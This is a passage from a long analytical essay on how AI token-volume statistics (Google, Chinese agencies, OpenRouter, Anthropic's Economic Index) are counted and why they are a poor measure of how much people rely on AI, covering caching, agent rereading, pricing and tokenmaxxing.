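Even with an agreed Chinese figure, the three totals cover different months. Google's is from May, China's is from June, and Exame reported the world estimate in early July, based partly on data ending in April. If world volume grows 14-fold in a year, or about 25% a month, June's count would be more than 50% higher than April's.

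The totals may also overlap. Google counts its own tokens, while China counts those of a whole country. It isn't clear whether China's count includes tokens used by a developer in Brazil who calls a model on a server in Hangzhou, or by a firm in Shanghai that uses a Google model through an office abroad. Microsoft's Foundry sells access to OpenAI's models, so adding Microsoft's and OpenAI's totals could count some tokens twice.

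Differences in what each publisher counts as a token could be larger still. If 85% of tokens were cached, as they are for agents on OpenRouter, a total that includes cached tokens would be almost seven times as large as one that doesn't. This makes even the ranking of Google and China uncertain. If Google left out cached tokens and China included them, Google's 3.2 quadrillion could be as much as 21 quadrillion by China's count. That is an extreme case, since much of Google's traffic doesn't come from agents, but no published information rules out a smaller discrepancy of this kind.

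Growth rates also depend on the type of token. Exponential View found that total volume grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while output tokens grew 30-fold. The firm treats input and reasoning tokens as a cost of production. It considers only output tokens, adjusted for the model's ability, to be close to a measure of what users receive.

Other world estimates conflict with this one and with the Chinese count. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) reported that the flash memory maker SanDisk expects AI systems to generate about 150 quadrillion tokens in 2026, which is 12.5 quadrillion a month or about 410 trillion a day. The investment research firm I/O Fund cited a tracker's estimate of 370 trillion a day for the industry, without explaining how the number was calculated. Both world figures are lower than the 500 trillion a day that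 CAICT reported for China alone.

TechRadar found SanDisk's figure plausible because Google's total is about a quarter of it. But TechRadar didn't consider China's total, and China's 500 trillion tokens a day and Google's 107 trillion together exceed SanDisk's world total by almost half. The figures can still be consistent if SanDisk counts only the tokens that models generate, while Google and China also count the tokens that models read. SanDisk's method makes this hard to check. The company estimated how many tokens the world's chips, memory and power supply could support, published few of its assumptions and labelled the results as illustrative. It also sells storage for the data centres that would produce those tokens.

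An auditor could answer most of these questions by checking which tokens each publisher includes. Google has a reason to avoid false numbers, since it announces its API rate on earnings calls, where misleading statements can bring lawsuits from investors. But a company can report an accurate figure without making clear what it covers, and the accountants who audit its revenue don't normally check its token counts.

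Comparisons within one series are safer, provided the publisher keeps the scope the same. Google's API rate is the best series for this because Google has described it in similar terms each quarter. It rose about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. The rise is good evidence that customers' software sent Google's models far more tokens than before, and this conclusion requires no assumptions about search summaries or Google's own engineers. It doesn't show how many customers switched to Google from other providers, whose token counts may have fallen as Google's rose.

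## Statistics from routing platforms

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, but its data is far more detailed than the totals that Google and Chinese officials publish. OpenRouter records which of several hundred models received each request and what the customer paid. Economists and journalists use this data to study how people choose between models, which a single developer's total cannot show.

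### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter charges customers for the tokens they use and keeps a fee of about 5%, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a report from the investment research firm Sacra. One account gives access to more than 400 models, so a customer can often switch models by changing a name in the code.

Besides token counts and timing, OpenRouter's records include the cost of each request and whether the customer cancelled it. They also include the customer's region, which OpenRouter takes from the billing address, so tokens used by programmers in Poland count as Asian if a bank in Singapore pays the bill.

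OpenRouter's public charts show which apps use the most tokens, but only for apps that identify themselves in their requests. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the chart for a plugin he had written. It showed 480 million tokens in a month for one small model, and he guessed that a single person generated much of that traffic.

### The study of 100 trillion tokens

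*State of AI*, the December 2025 study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read the requests, so they relied on topic labels from OpenRouter. Customers can let OpenRouter analyse their prompts in exchange for lower prices. OpenRouter sampled about 0.25% of prompts and ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each through a Google text classifier. The classifier scores its confidence in each topic from 0 to 1, and the researchers dropped labels below 0.5.

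The classifier received only a thousand characters of each prompt, or about 250 tokens. By late 2025, the average prompt on OpenRouter had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. The classifier therefore received about 4% of an average prompt and 1% of a long programming one. An agent's prompt often opens with standing instructions from the software, so if someone uses a coding agent to draft a will, the classifier could label the request as programming. The sample also excludes law firms and hospitals that refuse to share their prompts.

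Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from as low as 1.2% of weekly volume to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged 13% over the year. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged about 70%.

Programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than half. Aubakirova and colleagues date the 11% to early 2025, but OpenRouter has applied these labels consistently only since May of that year, so the starting point is uncertain. More attention went to the finding that roleplay, such as interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens. Open-weight models had a third of the traffic, so this was roughly a sixth of all tokens, not counting roleplay on closed models.

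Aubakirova and colleagues also define roleplay differently in the two editions of their study. They count adult content as roleplay in the paper, where it accounts for 15.4% of roleplay tokens, but list it as a separate category in the edition on OpenRouter's website.

Health and finance were among the categories with low volume and a high price per token, much like the clinic in the earlier example.

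Reasoning models' share of all tokens rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half. This share includes all of those models' input and output tokens, so it doesn't mean that half of all tokens were reasoning tokens.

Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%, and North America's share was below half for most of the period. But 83% of tokens were in English and only 5% in Simplified Chinese. Many customers who pay from Asia presumably work in English or send mostly code.

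The study's figures on returning customers come closest to evidence of dependence. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, and the same was true of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that customers had built their systems around a model that solved a problem for them. That may be right, but many of the other 60% could have moved to a newer model. The figures measure continued use of one version of one model, and a customer who switches models every month may depend on AI just as heavily.

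The researchers acknowledge that they studied one platform over a limited period. Their data leave out much use inside large companies, as well as models that people run on their own machines. They also had to infer agent use from tool calls and location from billing. They advise readers to treat the results as indicative, but elsewhere they call OpenRouter "a representative lens" on large-scale use, which is hard to accept given those gaps.

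The study was also written by people with an interest in the subject. Two of them work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter, and the other three work for OpenRouter. They conclude that no single model dominates and that developers should stay flexible and combine several, which is also the argument for buying OpenRouter's service. The numbers may be accurate, but people who want only one model have little reason to sign up for a router.

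### Growth since the study

OpenRouter's traffic has grown so much that the study now covers only a small part of its history. In their paper on job postings, Borri and colleagues report monthly totals and the share of tokens in responses that end with a call to an outside tool.

| Month | Tokens (trillions) | Share in responses ending in a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 8.5% |
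| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 63.8% |
| August 2026 | 379.8 | 70.8% |
| 1–27 September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The September figure equals about 125 trillion tokens a week. By late November the weekly total had doubled to 252 trillion, a pace of about 13 quadrillion a year.

Nobody knows what share of the world's tokens OpenRouter handles. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) derives the often-repeated figure of 2% by dividing OpenRouter's rate of about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026 by an estimated world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion. That total combines Google's 3.2 quadrillion with an allowance for other companies. The resulting share is 1.4% to 2%.

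SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage and they burn far more*, based on an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, puts OpenRouter's volume at 28 trillion tokens a week, or roughly 1% of the world total. Exponential View estimates the world total at more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, which would make OpenRouter's share 0.4% at most.

### People and agents

OpenRouter also classifies its traffic as human, mixed or agent use, based on seven behavioral signals. It hasn't published the signals' weights, so outsiders can't reproduce the classification. In August 2026 it attributed 7.3 trillion tokens a day to agents and 1.4 trillion to humans, both averaged over seven days.

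Agents' token use had grown about 14-fold since February, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. Human use had grown 2.8-fold, according to Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026). Based on these growth figures, agents and humans each used about half a trillion tokens a day in February.

A comparison of agents with humans leaves out the mixed class, which seems to be large. OpenRouter processed an average of 12.3 trillion tokens a day in August, by the monthly totals above. Agents and humans together account for 8.7 trillion, which leaves about 3.5 trillion, more than twice the human figure. If all of that were human use, agents would have used only 1.5 times as many tokens as people. If it were all agent use, they would have used almost eight times as many. Agents used more than people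 in either case, but the popular claim that they use five times as much leaves out more than a quarter of the traffic.

The tool-call measure gives a somewhat higher figure for agents, about 8.7 trillion tokens a day in August. The two methods probably classify some cases differently, such as when a person asks a chatbot a question that requires a web search, because the model calls a tool but a person is typing and reading.

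More than 85% of the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens were cached. Excluding cached tokens leaves about 1.1 trillion, which is less than the human total including cached tokens. The human total may also have been lower than usual because many people take holidays in August.

### What economists have learned from the records

Borri and colleagues used 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter data, from January 2024 to April 2026, to study share prices. They combined the weekly growth of tokens, spending and active users into one index, which they call the AI factor. For each American company they then estimated

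r = α + β · F + γ · m + ε

over the latest 13 weeks, where r is the company's weekly stock return, F the AI factor, m the return of the whole market and ε chance. The coefficient β shows how strongly the share price moves with AI use on OpenRouter once general market movements are taken out.

Every week they sorted companies into five groups by β, with about 680 in each. Over two years, the most exposed group returned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the least exposed, or roughly 31 points a year without compounding. The gap shrank to 0.35 points when they controlled for the returns of chip companies. It was 0.293 points, and only weakly significant, when they weighted all companies equally.

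This is decent evidence that OpenRouter's numbers reflect something investors care about. It is weaker evidence that they track AI use worldwide, because the release of a strong new model can raise token volume and move share prices in the same week. When Borri and colleagues excluded the weeks of major releases, the gap fell to 0.343 points but remained significant. They add that the data cover an early and unusual period and probably overrepresent developers.

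In the paper on job postings described earlier, Borri, Liu, Tsyvinski and Anton Cheremukhin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas apply a similar method to agentic tokens and 34.8 million American job advertisements. Their main result is that companies more exposed to agents advertised fewer jobs over the next six months. But investors might have lowered their valuations of companies that were already about to hire less.

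To deal with this problem, Borri and colleagues used each company's exposure from just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job postings over the following six months. There was no significant difference before the release. The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level, and advertised wages didn't fall.

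The industry results are harder to explain. The effect was largest in health care, at 6.71%, and too small to distinguish from zero in high technology and telecoms. If companies were cutting jobs because their own agents did the work, the effect should appear first at technology companies, since programming is a large part of what OpenRouter's customers do. Perhaps the share prices reflect investors' expectations about whole industries more than any company's use of agents. Exposure alone also explains only about 1% of the variation between companies in the growth of job postings.

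Both papers use week-to-week growth on OpenRouter instead of levels, so its usage doesn't have to be representative of usage everywhere. Their results do depend on OpenRouter's growth moving with growth elsewhere, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. The weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter has a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points. Agent use across the economy is unlikely to swing that much in a week, so part of the movement probably comes from a few large customers arriving or leaving. Other researchers can't easily check this, because OpenRouter licensed the data on terms that keep the original records private.

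### Who is missing

OpenRouter's users may not be typical of people who use AI. Borri and colleagues found that the average account uses more than five models and that 70% of accounts use at least two providers. SaaStr calls OpenRouter's data a fair proxy for global trends because half of the volume comes from the United States and half from elsewhere, but this geographic spread does not show that the users are typical.

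Among software users, customers with direct contracts are the largest group missing from routing platforms' data. A company that sends millions of requests to one developer can negotiate its own price and avoid the router's fee. In October 2026, Google's API processed tokens at a rate of about 1.4 quadrillion a month, roughly twice OpenRouter's rate across all its models.

OpenRouter's data also excludes people who use chatbots through a developer's own app. OpenRouter has millions of accounts, while the Gemini app alone has a billion users. Some of OpenRouter's human traffic comes from apps that other companies have built on its service, which may be one reason roleplay is so prominent.

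The most serious gap in the data for measuring dependence may be the absence of firms that have settled on one model and see no need for a router. A hospital that has spent a year building its records system around a single model could find it very hard to switch. OpenRouter's customers pay for the ability to switch, so the study's account of rapid switching and healthy competition is likely too optimistic about everyone else.

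Some AI usage also goes through rival routers. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* lists several, including LiteLLM, which customers can run on their own machines. LiteLLM suffered a serious security attack in March 2026, and any customer who moved to OpenRouter afterwards added to OpenRouter's total without using any more AI.

These gaps would matter less for trends if use outside OpenRouter grew at the same rate. Google's API figures offer a rough test. Google's rate rose by 38% between its announcements in April and July 2026, while OpenRouter's average daily volume rose by 163% between the same two months. Google may have lost customers to other developers, so this doesn't prove that the whole market grew more slowly than OpenRouter. But using OpenRouter to estimate the growth of Google's API would have given a figure about four times too high.

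### Do Chinese models lead the world?

By the summer of 2026, Chinese models were processing more than half of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Sacra. DeepSeek's models processed about 3 trillion tokens a day, Tencent's 1.8 trillion, Xiaomi's 760 billion and Z.ai's 570 billion. These add up to 6.1 trillion, half of the platform's daily average for August. Sacra puts the Chinese share in mid-2025 at about 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the 13% average that Aubakirova and colleagues found for the year to November 2025, but the rise is large on either figure.

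The OpenRouter ranking includes almost none of Google's traffic. In May, Google alone processed 17 times as many tokens a day as those four Chinese developers did on OpenRouter in the summer. The ranking therefore does not support the claim in news reports that Chinese models lead the world in usage.

The ranking also counts tokens rather than money. In the 2025 study, customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 for a version of DeepSeek V3. If both models processed the same number of tokens at those prices, 83% of the spending would go to Claude. Sacra reports that developers increasingly send easier tasks to cheaper open-weight models and keep expensive models for harder work. A lead in tokens could therefore mean that Chinese models do most of the easy work.

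"Chinese" here refers to where a developer is based. An American company can run a DeepSeek model on American machines for American customers, and the tokens still count as Chinese. The figure is therefore useful for judging which developers' models people choose, but a poor guide to which country's companies could cut off the service.

Borri and colleagues found a weekly gap in stock returns of 0.516 points when they measured exposure using only closed models, compared with 0.230 points for open-weight models. In the job-postings paper, exposure to agentic use of open-weight models predicted little. Open-weight models, where Chinese developers are strongest, seem to be the part of OpenRouter's traffic least connected to American companies, at least as investors see them.

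The claim could still be true. OpenRouter's data exclude most users of American chatbots, but they also exclude almost everyone who uses AI inside China, where most tokens presumably go through Chinese models. Chinese models could be about level with those from the rest of the world if CAICT's count of Chinese use is right, but American models are probably well ahead if CCID's lower count is.

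## Why token volume can grow faster than use

OpenRouter processed almost 18 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in September 2025, but the amount of work its customers gave AI probably grew less than that. Many of the added tokens came from agents, which need far more tokens to finish a task than a chatbot needs to answer a question. To measure growth in use, an analyst has to separate the number of tasks from the number of tokens per task.

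### Splitting growth into four factors

Token volume is the product of four numbers:

T = N · k · m · s

Here T is the number of tokens processed in a period, N the number of users, k the average number of tasks per user, m the average number of model calls per task and s the average number of tokens per call. A call is one request to a model and its reply. The product N · k is the number of tasks, which comes closest to what people mean by use, and m · s is the number of tokens per task.

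The table shows a made-up company whose token volume rises sevenfold in a year while its number of users rises by half.

| | Before | After | Growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5× | 20.8% |
| Tasks per user per day | 6 | 8 | 1.33× | 14.8% |
| Calls per task | 4 | 7 | 1.75× | 28.8% |
| Tokens per call | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2× | 35.6% |
| Tokens per day | 48 million | 336 million | 7× | 100% |

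The growth rates multiply, so the shares in the last column are calculated with logarithms (for users, ln 1.5 / ln 7). The company's staff doubled the number of tasks they gave AI, from 6,000 to 12,000 a day, and each task took 3.5 times as many tokens. Publishers of token totals sometimes report the number of users but almost never the other three factors, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation.

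Average tokens per task can also rise because people shift toward kinds of task that use more tokens, even if each kind uses as many as before. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a programming task takes an agent about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. *The Shape of The AI Economy*, by The Business Engineer, gives averages of 4.17 million tokens for the agent task and 3,390 for the chat. If people replaced one in every thousand of those chats with an agent task, the average would rise to about 7,560 tokens, and total volume would more than double with the same number of tasks.

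Something like this seems to have happened on OpenRouter. The Business Engineer reports that the share of prompts leading to a tool call rose from about 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026. By then, responses that ended in a tool call accounted for more than half of all tokens. If both figures describe the same traffic, requests that led to a tool call used, on average, roughly six to ten times as many tokens as those that didn't.

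### Reasoning and longer context

Reasoning models add tokens that the user never sees. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. The model also cost 150 times as much on reasoning tasks, so its price per token must have been about nine times as high.

Reasoning models can't explain all of the growth in Google's token total, which rose 50-fold in the year to May 2025. Even if every request had moved to a reasoning model and used 17 times as many tokens as a result, a threefold rise would remain unexplained.

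More recent measurements show how much a single setting can affect token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five programming problems at three levels of "thinking effort". The average cost per run rose from 11.7 cents at the lowest level to 56.1 cents at the highest. All runs had the same price list, so token use rose nearly in proportion to cost. A software company that changed the default from the lowest level to the highest could therefore raise its customers' token use almost fivefold.

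The number of tokens per call rises as people paste in longer documents and the software around the model adds more background. But a longer prompt can also reduce the total a task uses. When Smékal cut full descriptions of programming problems down to short user stories, the cost rose by 29.7%, because the agent needed more steps to work out the missing details. For one problem, the cost more than doubled.

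### Agents that reread their history

The software around an agent resends the whole history at every step, just as it did for each question about the contract. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the fiftieth. Over n steps that each add g tokens, it reads

g · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. For fifty steps, this comes to 2.55 million. Only 100,000 of those tokens are new, so about 96% of what the model reads is text it has read before. An agent that takes a hundred steps reads 10.1 million tokens, or four times as many for twice the work.

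An agent's token use also depends on the order of its steps. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for predicting token use in which text added early in a task is counted again in full at every later call. A 10,000-token file adds 450,000 tokens of rereading if the agent opens it at step 5 of 50, but only 50,000 if the agent opens it at step 45.

The fifty-step case is a simplification, since real steps vary in length and some software trims or summarizes the history. Still, its result is close to Smékal's measurement that Kimi K3 read 96.3% of its input from the cache. The match is partly luck, because the share depends on the number of steps, but any agent that takes dozens of steps and keeps its full history will mostly reread earlier input.

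### The same task at different prices in tokens

Token use varies from one run to the next, even with the same task and model. Bai and colleagues had each of eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but it could use up to 30 times as many. Smékal found a narrower spread, with most repeats within a factor of about 1.34 of the typical run. Ouyang and colleagues, who collected 11,712 runs with six models, report differences of more than tenfold on the same task.

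Some of these differences have systematic causes, such as failure, so they don't average out in a national total as random differences largely would. Kimi-K2, an older model, used about two million more tokens on problems that none of the eight models could solve than on problems that all of them solved. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents kept opening and editing the same files, and they were no more accurate than in runs with moderate token use. Volume can therefore rise because people give agents tasks that are too hard for them.

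The difficulty of a problem for humans is a weak guide to how many tokens an AI will use on it. Professional developers estimated how long each problem would take a person, and the rank correlation between their estimates and token use was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About one in fifteen problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. So a token total wouldn't show how much human labour the work would have required, even if all the tokens came from successful work.

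### Images, tokenizers and features nobody asked for

A photograph of a menu can take more tokens than the typed names of the dishes, so volume may rise when people switch from typing to taking pictures. Outsiders can't tell how much this adds to published totals without a breakdown by type of data.

A new tokenizer also changes the count, but only once, when the company replaces the model. It therefore produces a jump in the series and can't explain growth that continues for years.

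Features that run automatically, like Google's search summaries, are harder to account for because they raise the number of tasks as well as the number of tokens. An office worker might ask a chatbot five questions a day at 2,000 tokens each. Her employer then installs a mail program that summarizes all 60 of her incoming messages at 1,500 tokens each. Her daily total rises from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and her recorded tasks rise from 5 to 65. If she ignores the summaries, she relies on AI no more than before. An analyst who had all four factors would still misjudge her reliance unless the records showed whether she or the software started each task.

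### Falling prices

Exponential View estimates a price elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8 at the main providers, according to Exame, so customers use 12% to 18% more tokens when prices fall by 10%. When elasticity is above one, total spending rises as prices fall. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) described this pattern in June.

The average price per million tokens fell from $17 to $2 in about two years, according to Epoch AI figures that Exponential View cites. If the elasticity held over the whole fall, cheaper tokens alone would have raised volume between 13-fold and 47-fold. That looks too high, because models also improved greatly in those two years and people would surely have used better models more even at the old price. Estimating the elasticity by comparing prices and volumes over time can easily overstate the effect of price cuts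 by including growth that came from better models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by holding the model's quality constant. Several hosts often run the same model at different prices, so the paper measures how each host's volume responded to day-to-day changes in its price. It finds an elasticity just above one, and part of that response must come from customers switching hosts, which doesn't raise the total. The paper concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use more of it overall. But its estimate covers only the short run, and a company that builds a new product because tokens have become affordable may need months to do it. The long-run figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

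Customers may not be paying less per token. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price people paid per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly stable during 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, adds that the price of Google's flagship models rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Growth on OpenRouter in 2025 therefore probably had more to do with customers getting more done per dollar than with getting more tokens per dollar.

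Where prices did fall, the new tasks are on average less important to the people who pay for them than the earlier ones. A company that uses AI for a task at $2 per million tokens, but wouldn't at $17, doesn't value the task enough to pay the old price. There are exceptions, such as a poor school that badly needed an AI tutor and couldn't afford one. But in general, growth from price cuts should add less dependence per token than earlier use did.

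### Token targets at work

In early 2026 some technology companies began to treat high token use as a sign of a productive employee, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer who earned $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, The Decoder reported.

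Meta's Claudeonomics leaderboard, mentioned earlier, ranked about 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 700 million per employee, and more than Microsoft's Foundry processed for all its customers in its record month a year earlier. The top user reached 281 billion. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers.

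*The Pulse* describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted tokens to meet usage targets. Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* reports that some Amazon employees admitted to using AI for irrelevant tasks to reach internal targets.

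These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An engineer who isn't rewarded for using tokens will run an agent only when she expects it to help, so her token count partly reflects her work. Once her employer ranks people by tokens, she also has a reason to run the agent that is unrelated to her work. Cheating is easy because an agent rereads earlier tokens at each step. An agent that takes 500 pointless steps overnight, adding 2,000 new tokens at each step, reads about 250 million tokens. Three such nights would exceed the monthly average on Meta's leaderboard.

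The costs soon led companies to reconsider. According to the newsletter Generative AI for Curious People, Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he had seen no evidence that higher token use made people more productive. LeadDev cites a survey in which only 19% of respondents called tokenmaxxing effective. IBM says the practice is in general decline.

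Padding of this kind can't explain much of the growth in world totals. Meta's 60 trillion tokens were about 0.2% of Exponential View's monthly estimate for the world, and much of Meta's use was presumably genuine. Padding could distort comparisons between companies or employees more, since the heaviest users may have been trying to look busy. Token use may also fall sharply when a company drops its target, without any loss of useful work.

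### When volume falls and reliance grows

More efficient models can have the opposite effect, making token volume grow more slowly than use. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 used on average over 1.5 million fewer tokens per problem than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi-K2. It also used fewer tokens than they did on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so the difference was not only due to giving up early. In June 2026, Microsoft released a model that solved a respectable share of the same set of problems with about a third of the tokens that Claude Haiku 4.5 used, according to Tunguz (2026).

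Suppose an insurer's AI settles 1,000 claims a day at 90,000 tokens each. A year later, a more efficient model settles 2,500 claims a day at 30,000 tokens each, and the insurer has let most of its claims staff go. The insurer could now hardly operate without AI, but measured by tokens, its reliance has fallen slightly, from 90 million to 75 million a day.

### Corrected measures

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to correct raw token volume, and these corrections give agents very different weights. The table applies them to the fifty-step agent task above and to a chat question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. It assumes that the agent writes 500 tokens at each step and that a million tokens cost $1 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $5 for output.

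| Measure | Agent task | Chat question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2,575,000 | 1,500 | about 1,700 |
| Spending | $0.47 | $0.0035 | about 130 |
| Uncached input tokens | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Completed tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

He et al. class input and reasoning tokens as intermediate products, like the flour in a loaf of bread, and Exponential View prefers to count output tokens for the same reason. It found that total tokens grew 39-fold up to April 2026 and output tokens 30-fold, a surprisingly small gap. If rereading and hidden reasoning had caused most of the growth, output would have lagged much further behind. But agents also write code and tool commands at every step, most of which nobody reads, so output can grow faster than the number of tasks. Agents' share of OpenRouter's traffic has also risen a good deal since April.

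An output count understates work that is mainly reading. A model that checks a 200-page contract and replies "no problems found" produces only a few tokens, and the clinic's triage model needs only one word per patient. Outsiders may also struggle to obtain the count, because providers such as OpenAI bill reasoning tokens as output.

Exponential View also multiplies output tokens by a score for the model's ability. The result grew between 33-fold and 59-fold, depending on which index of ability the firm used, so the choice of index matters more than the original correction did. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) adjusts American AI production for quality using the falling price of a fixed level of performance and the pace of algorithmic progress. It estimates that spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by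 over 2,000%. Such figures may be useful for studying productivity, but they are a doubtful guide to reliance, since a better model can answer the same birthday-poem request without anyone depending on it more.

Counting only uncached tokens removes most of the rereading, but it makes the count depend on how providers handle caching. The fifty-step task counts as 100,000 input tokens if the provider caches everything and 2.55 million if it caches nothing. Cached results also expire, in some cases after five minutes. If a programmer goes to lunch in the middle of a task, the agent's whole history may count as new when she returns.

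Measuring spending instead of tokens gives more weight to the tokens that cost more to produce. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of tokens and 51.1% of the cost. Rereading can still affect spending, though. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest part of the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Spending also misses free use and falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, so a company that switches could do the same work for about a tenth of the money.

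Spending can be especially misleading when AI replaces people. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that when a client has AI draft a simple document instead of paying a lawyer, a few dollars of tokens replace the lawyer's fee. The client now relies on AI for legal work but spends very little on it.

The number of **completed tasks** is the measure closest to use, and it doesn't rise when an agent rereads its history or repeats steps without making progress. It is also the hardest to obtain. Bai and colleagues could tell whether an agent had finished because their programming problems came with tests, but most real requests don't. Someone would also have to decide whether a conversation with ten questions is one task or ten. A plain count also treats a spelling correction and a month's bookkeeping as equal. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) faced a related problem in *The Token Efficiency Index*,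 which scored 39 organizations on how efficiently they used tokens. Their index penalizes the use of expensive models, and they concede that it can't show whether a task was hard enough to need one.

If a company published its number of tasks alongside its token total, outsiders could at least calculate tokens per task. Microsoft did list average token usage in the description of its June model, but that figure comes from test problems, not customers' work.

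## Economic indices built from usage records

The usage-based indices that Anthropic and OpenAI publish come closest to counting tasks. But the indices give percentages, so they show what people use Claude and ChatGPT for, but not how much people use them.

### From a private conversation to a percentage

Suppose a bakery owner in Bogotá asks Claude why her payroll spreadsheet gives the wrong totals, and she has a corrected version after six exchanges. Her conversation may become part of the Anthropic Economic Index. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January 2026 edition, describes the index.

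For that edition, Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts on Claude.ai and a million records from its API, all from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. A Claude model then answered fixed questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work, coursework or personal use, and how long a competent professional would have needed without AI. Anthropic's researchers work with the combined answers and don't read the conversations.

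The model also matches each conversation to the most similar task in O*NET, an American database of what people in each occupation do. The baker's request would probably match correcting software errors, the most common task in the conversations. O*NET links that task to computer occupations, so her conversation would count as computer work even though she is a baker.

A second classification groups the requests themselves. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), for example, requests for help with cover letters form a small group inside a larger one for job application documents. This classification includes uses that no occupation covers, such as relationship advice. The grouping relies on Clio, a privacy-preserving system. The description of *aieconindex*, a free software package for reading the index's data, lists Clio as one of its foundations.

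Finally, Anthropic leaves out small groups. The *Data Documentation* for the January edition sets a minimum of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. The company infers location from IP addresses and doesn't break down API use by country. Data withheld for privacy goes into the same "not_classified" category as conversations the model couldn't classify. Rare uses are the most likely to be lost this way, and some of these could have high stakes, like the clinic's triage.

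### Use per person

To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of people aged 15 to 64:

AUI = (share of Claude use) / (share of working-age population)

The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. In August 2025 the United States had 21.6% of conversations and an index of 3.62, so its share of the population in the calculation must have been about 6%. Its share of the world's working-age people is about 4%, so the calculation presumably leaves out China and other countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. An index of 1 would then mean average use among the countries Claude serves, and a world average would be lower.

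Israel had the highest index that August, at 7.00, while India had 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. In the June 2026 update, Australia led with 6.40, and Uruguay came 33rd of 121 countries with 1.89, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*.

A country's index can fall even when its people use Claude more. Denmark's fell from 2.31 in August 2025 to 2.1 in November, possibly because use grew faster elsewhere. Small countries' figures are also noisy. Malta's index of 2.83 came from 283 conversations, few enough that chance alone could move it by about 12% in either direction.

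The index also excludes use of other companies' models, so a country where most people use ChatGPT or a local chatbot will seem to use little AI. But the pattern across countries probably reflects more than Claude's popularity. Appel and colleagues found that countries with 10% higher output per working-age person had about 7% more Claude use per person, and that income accounted for about 71% of the variation between countries.

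### Observed exposure

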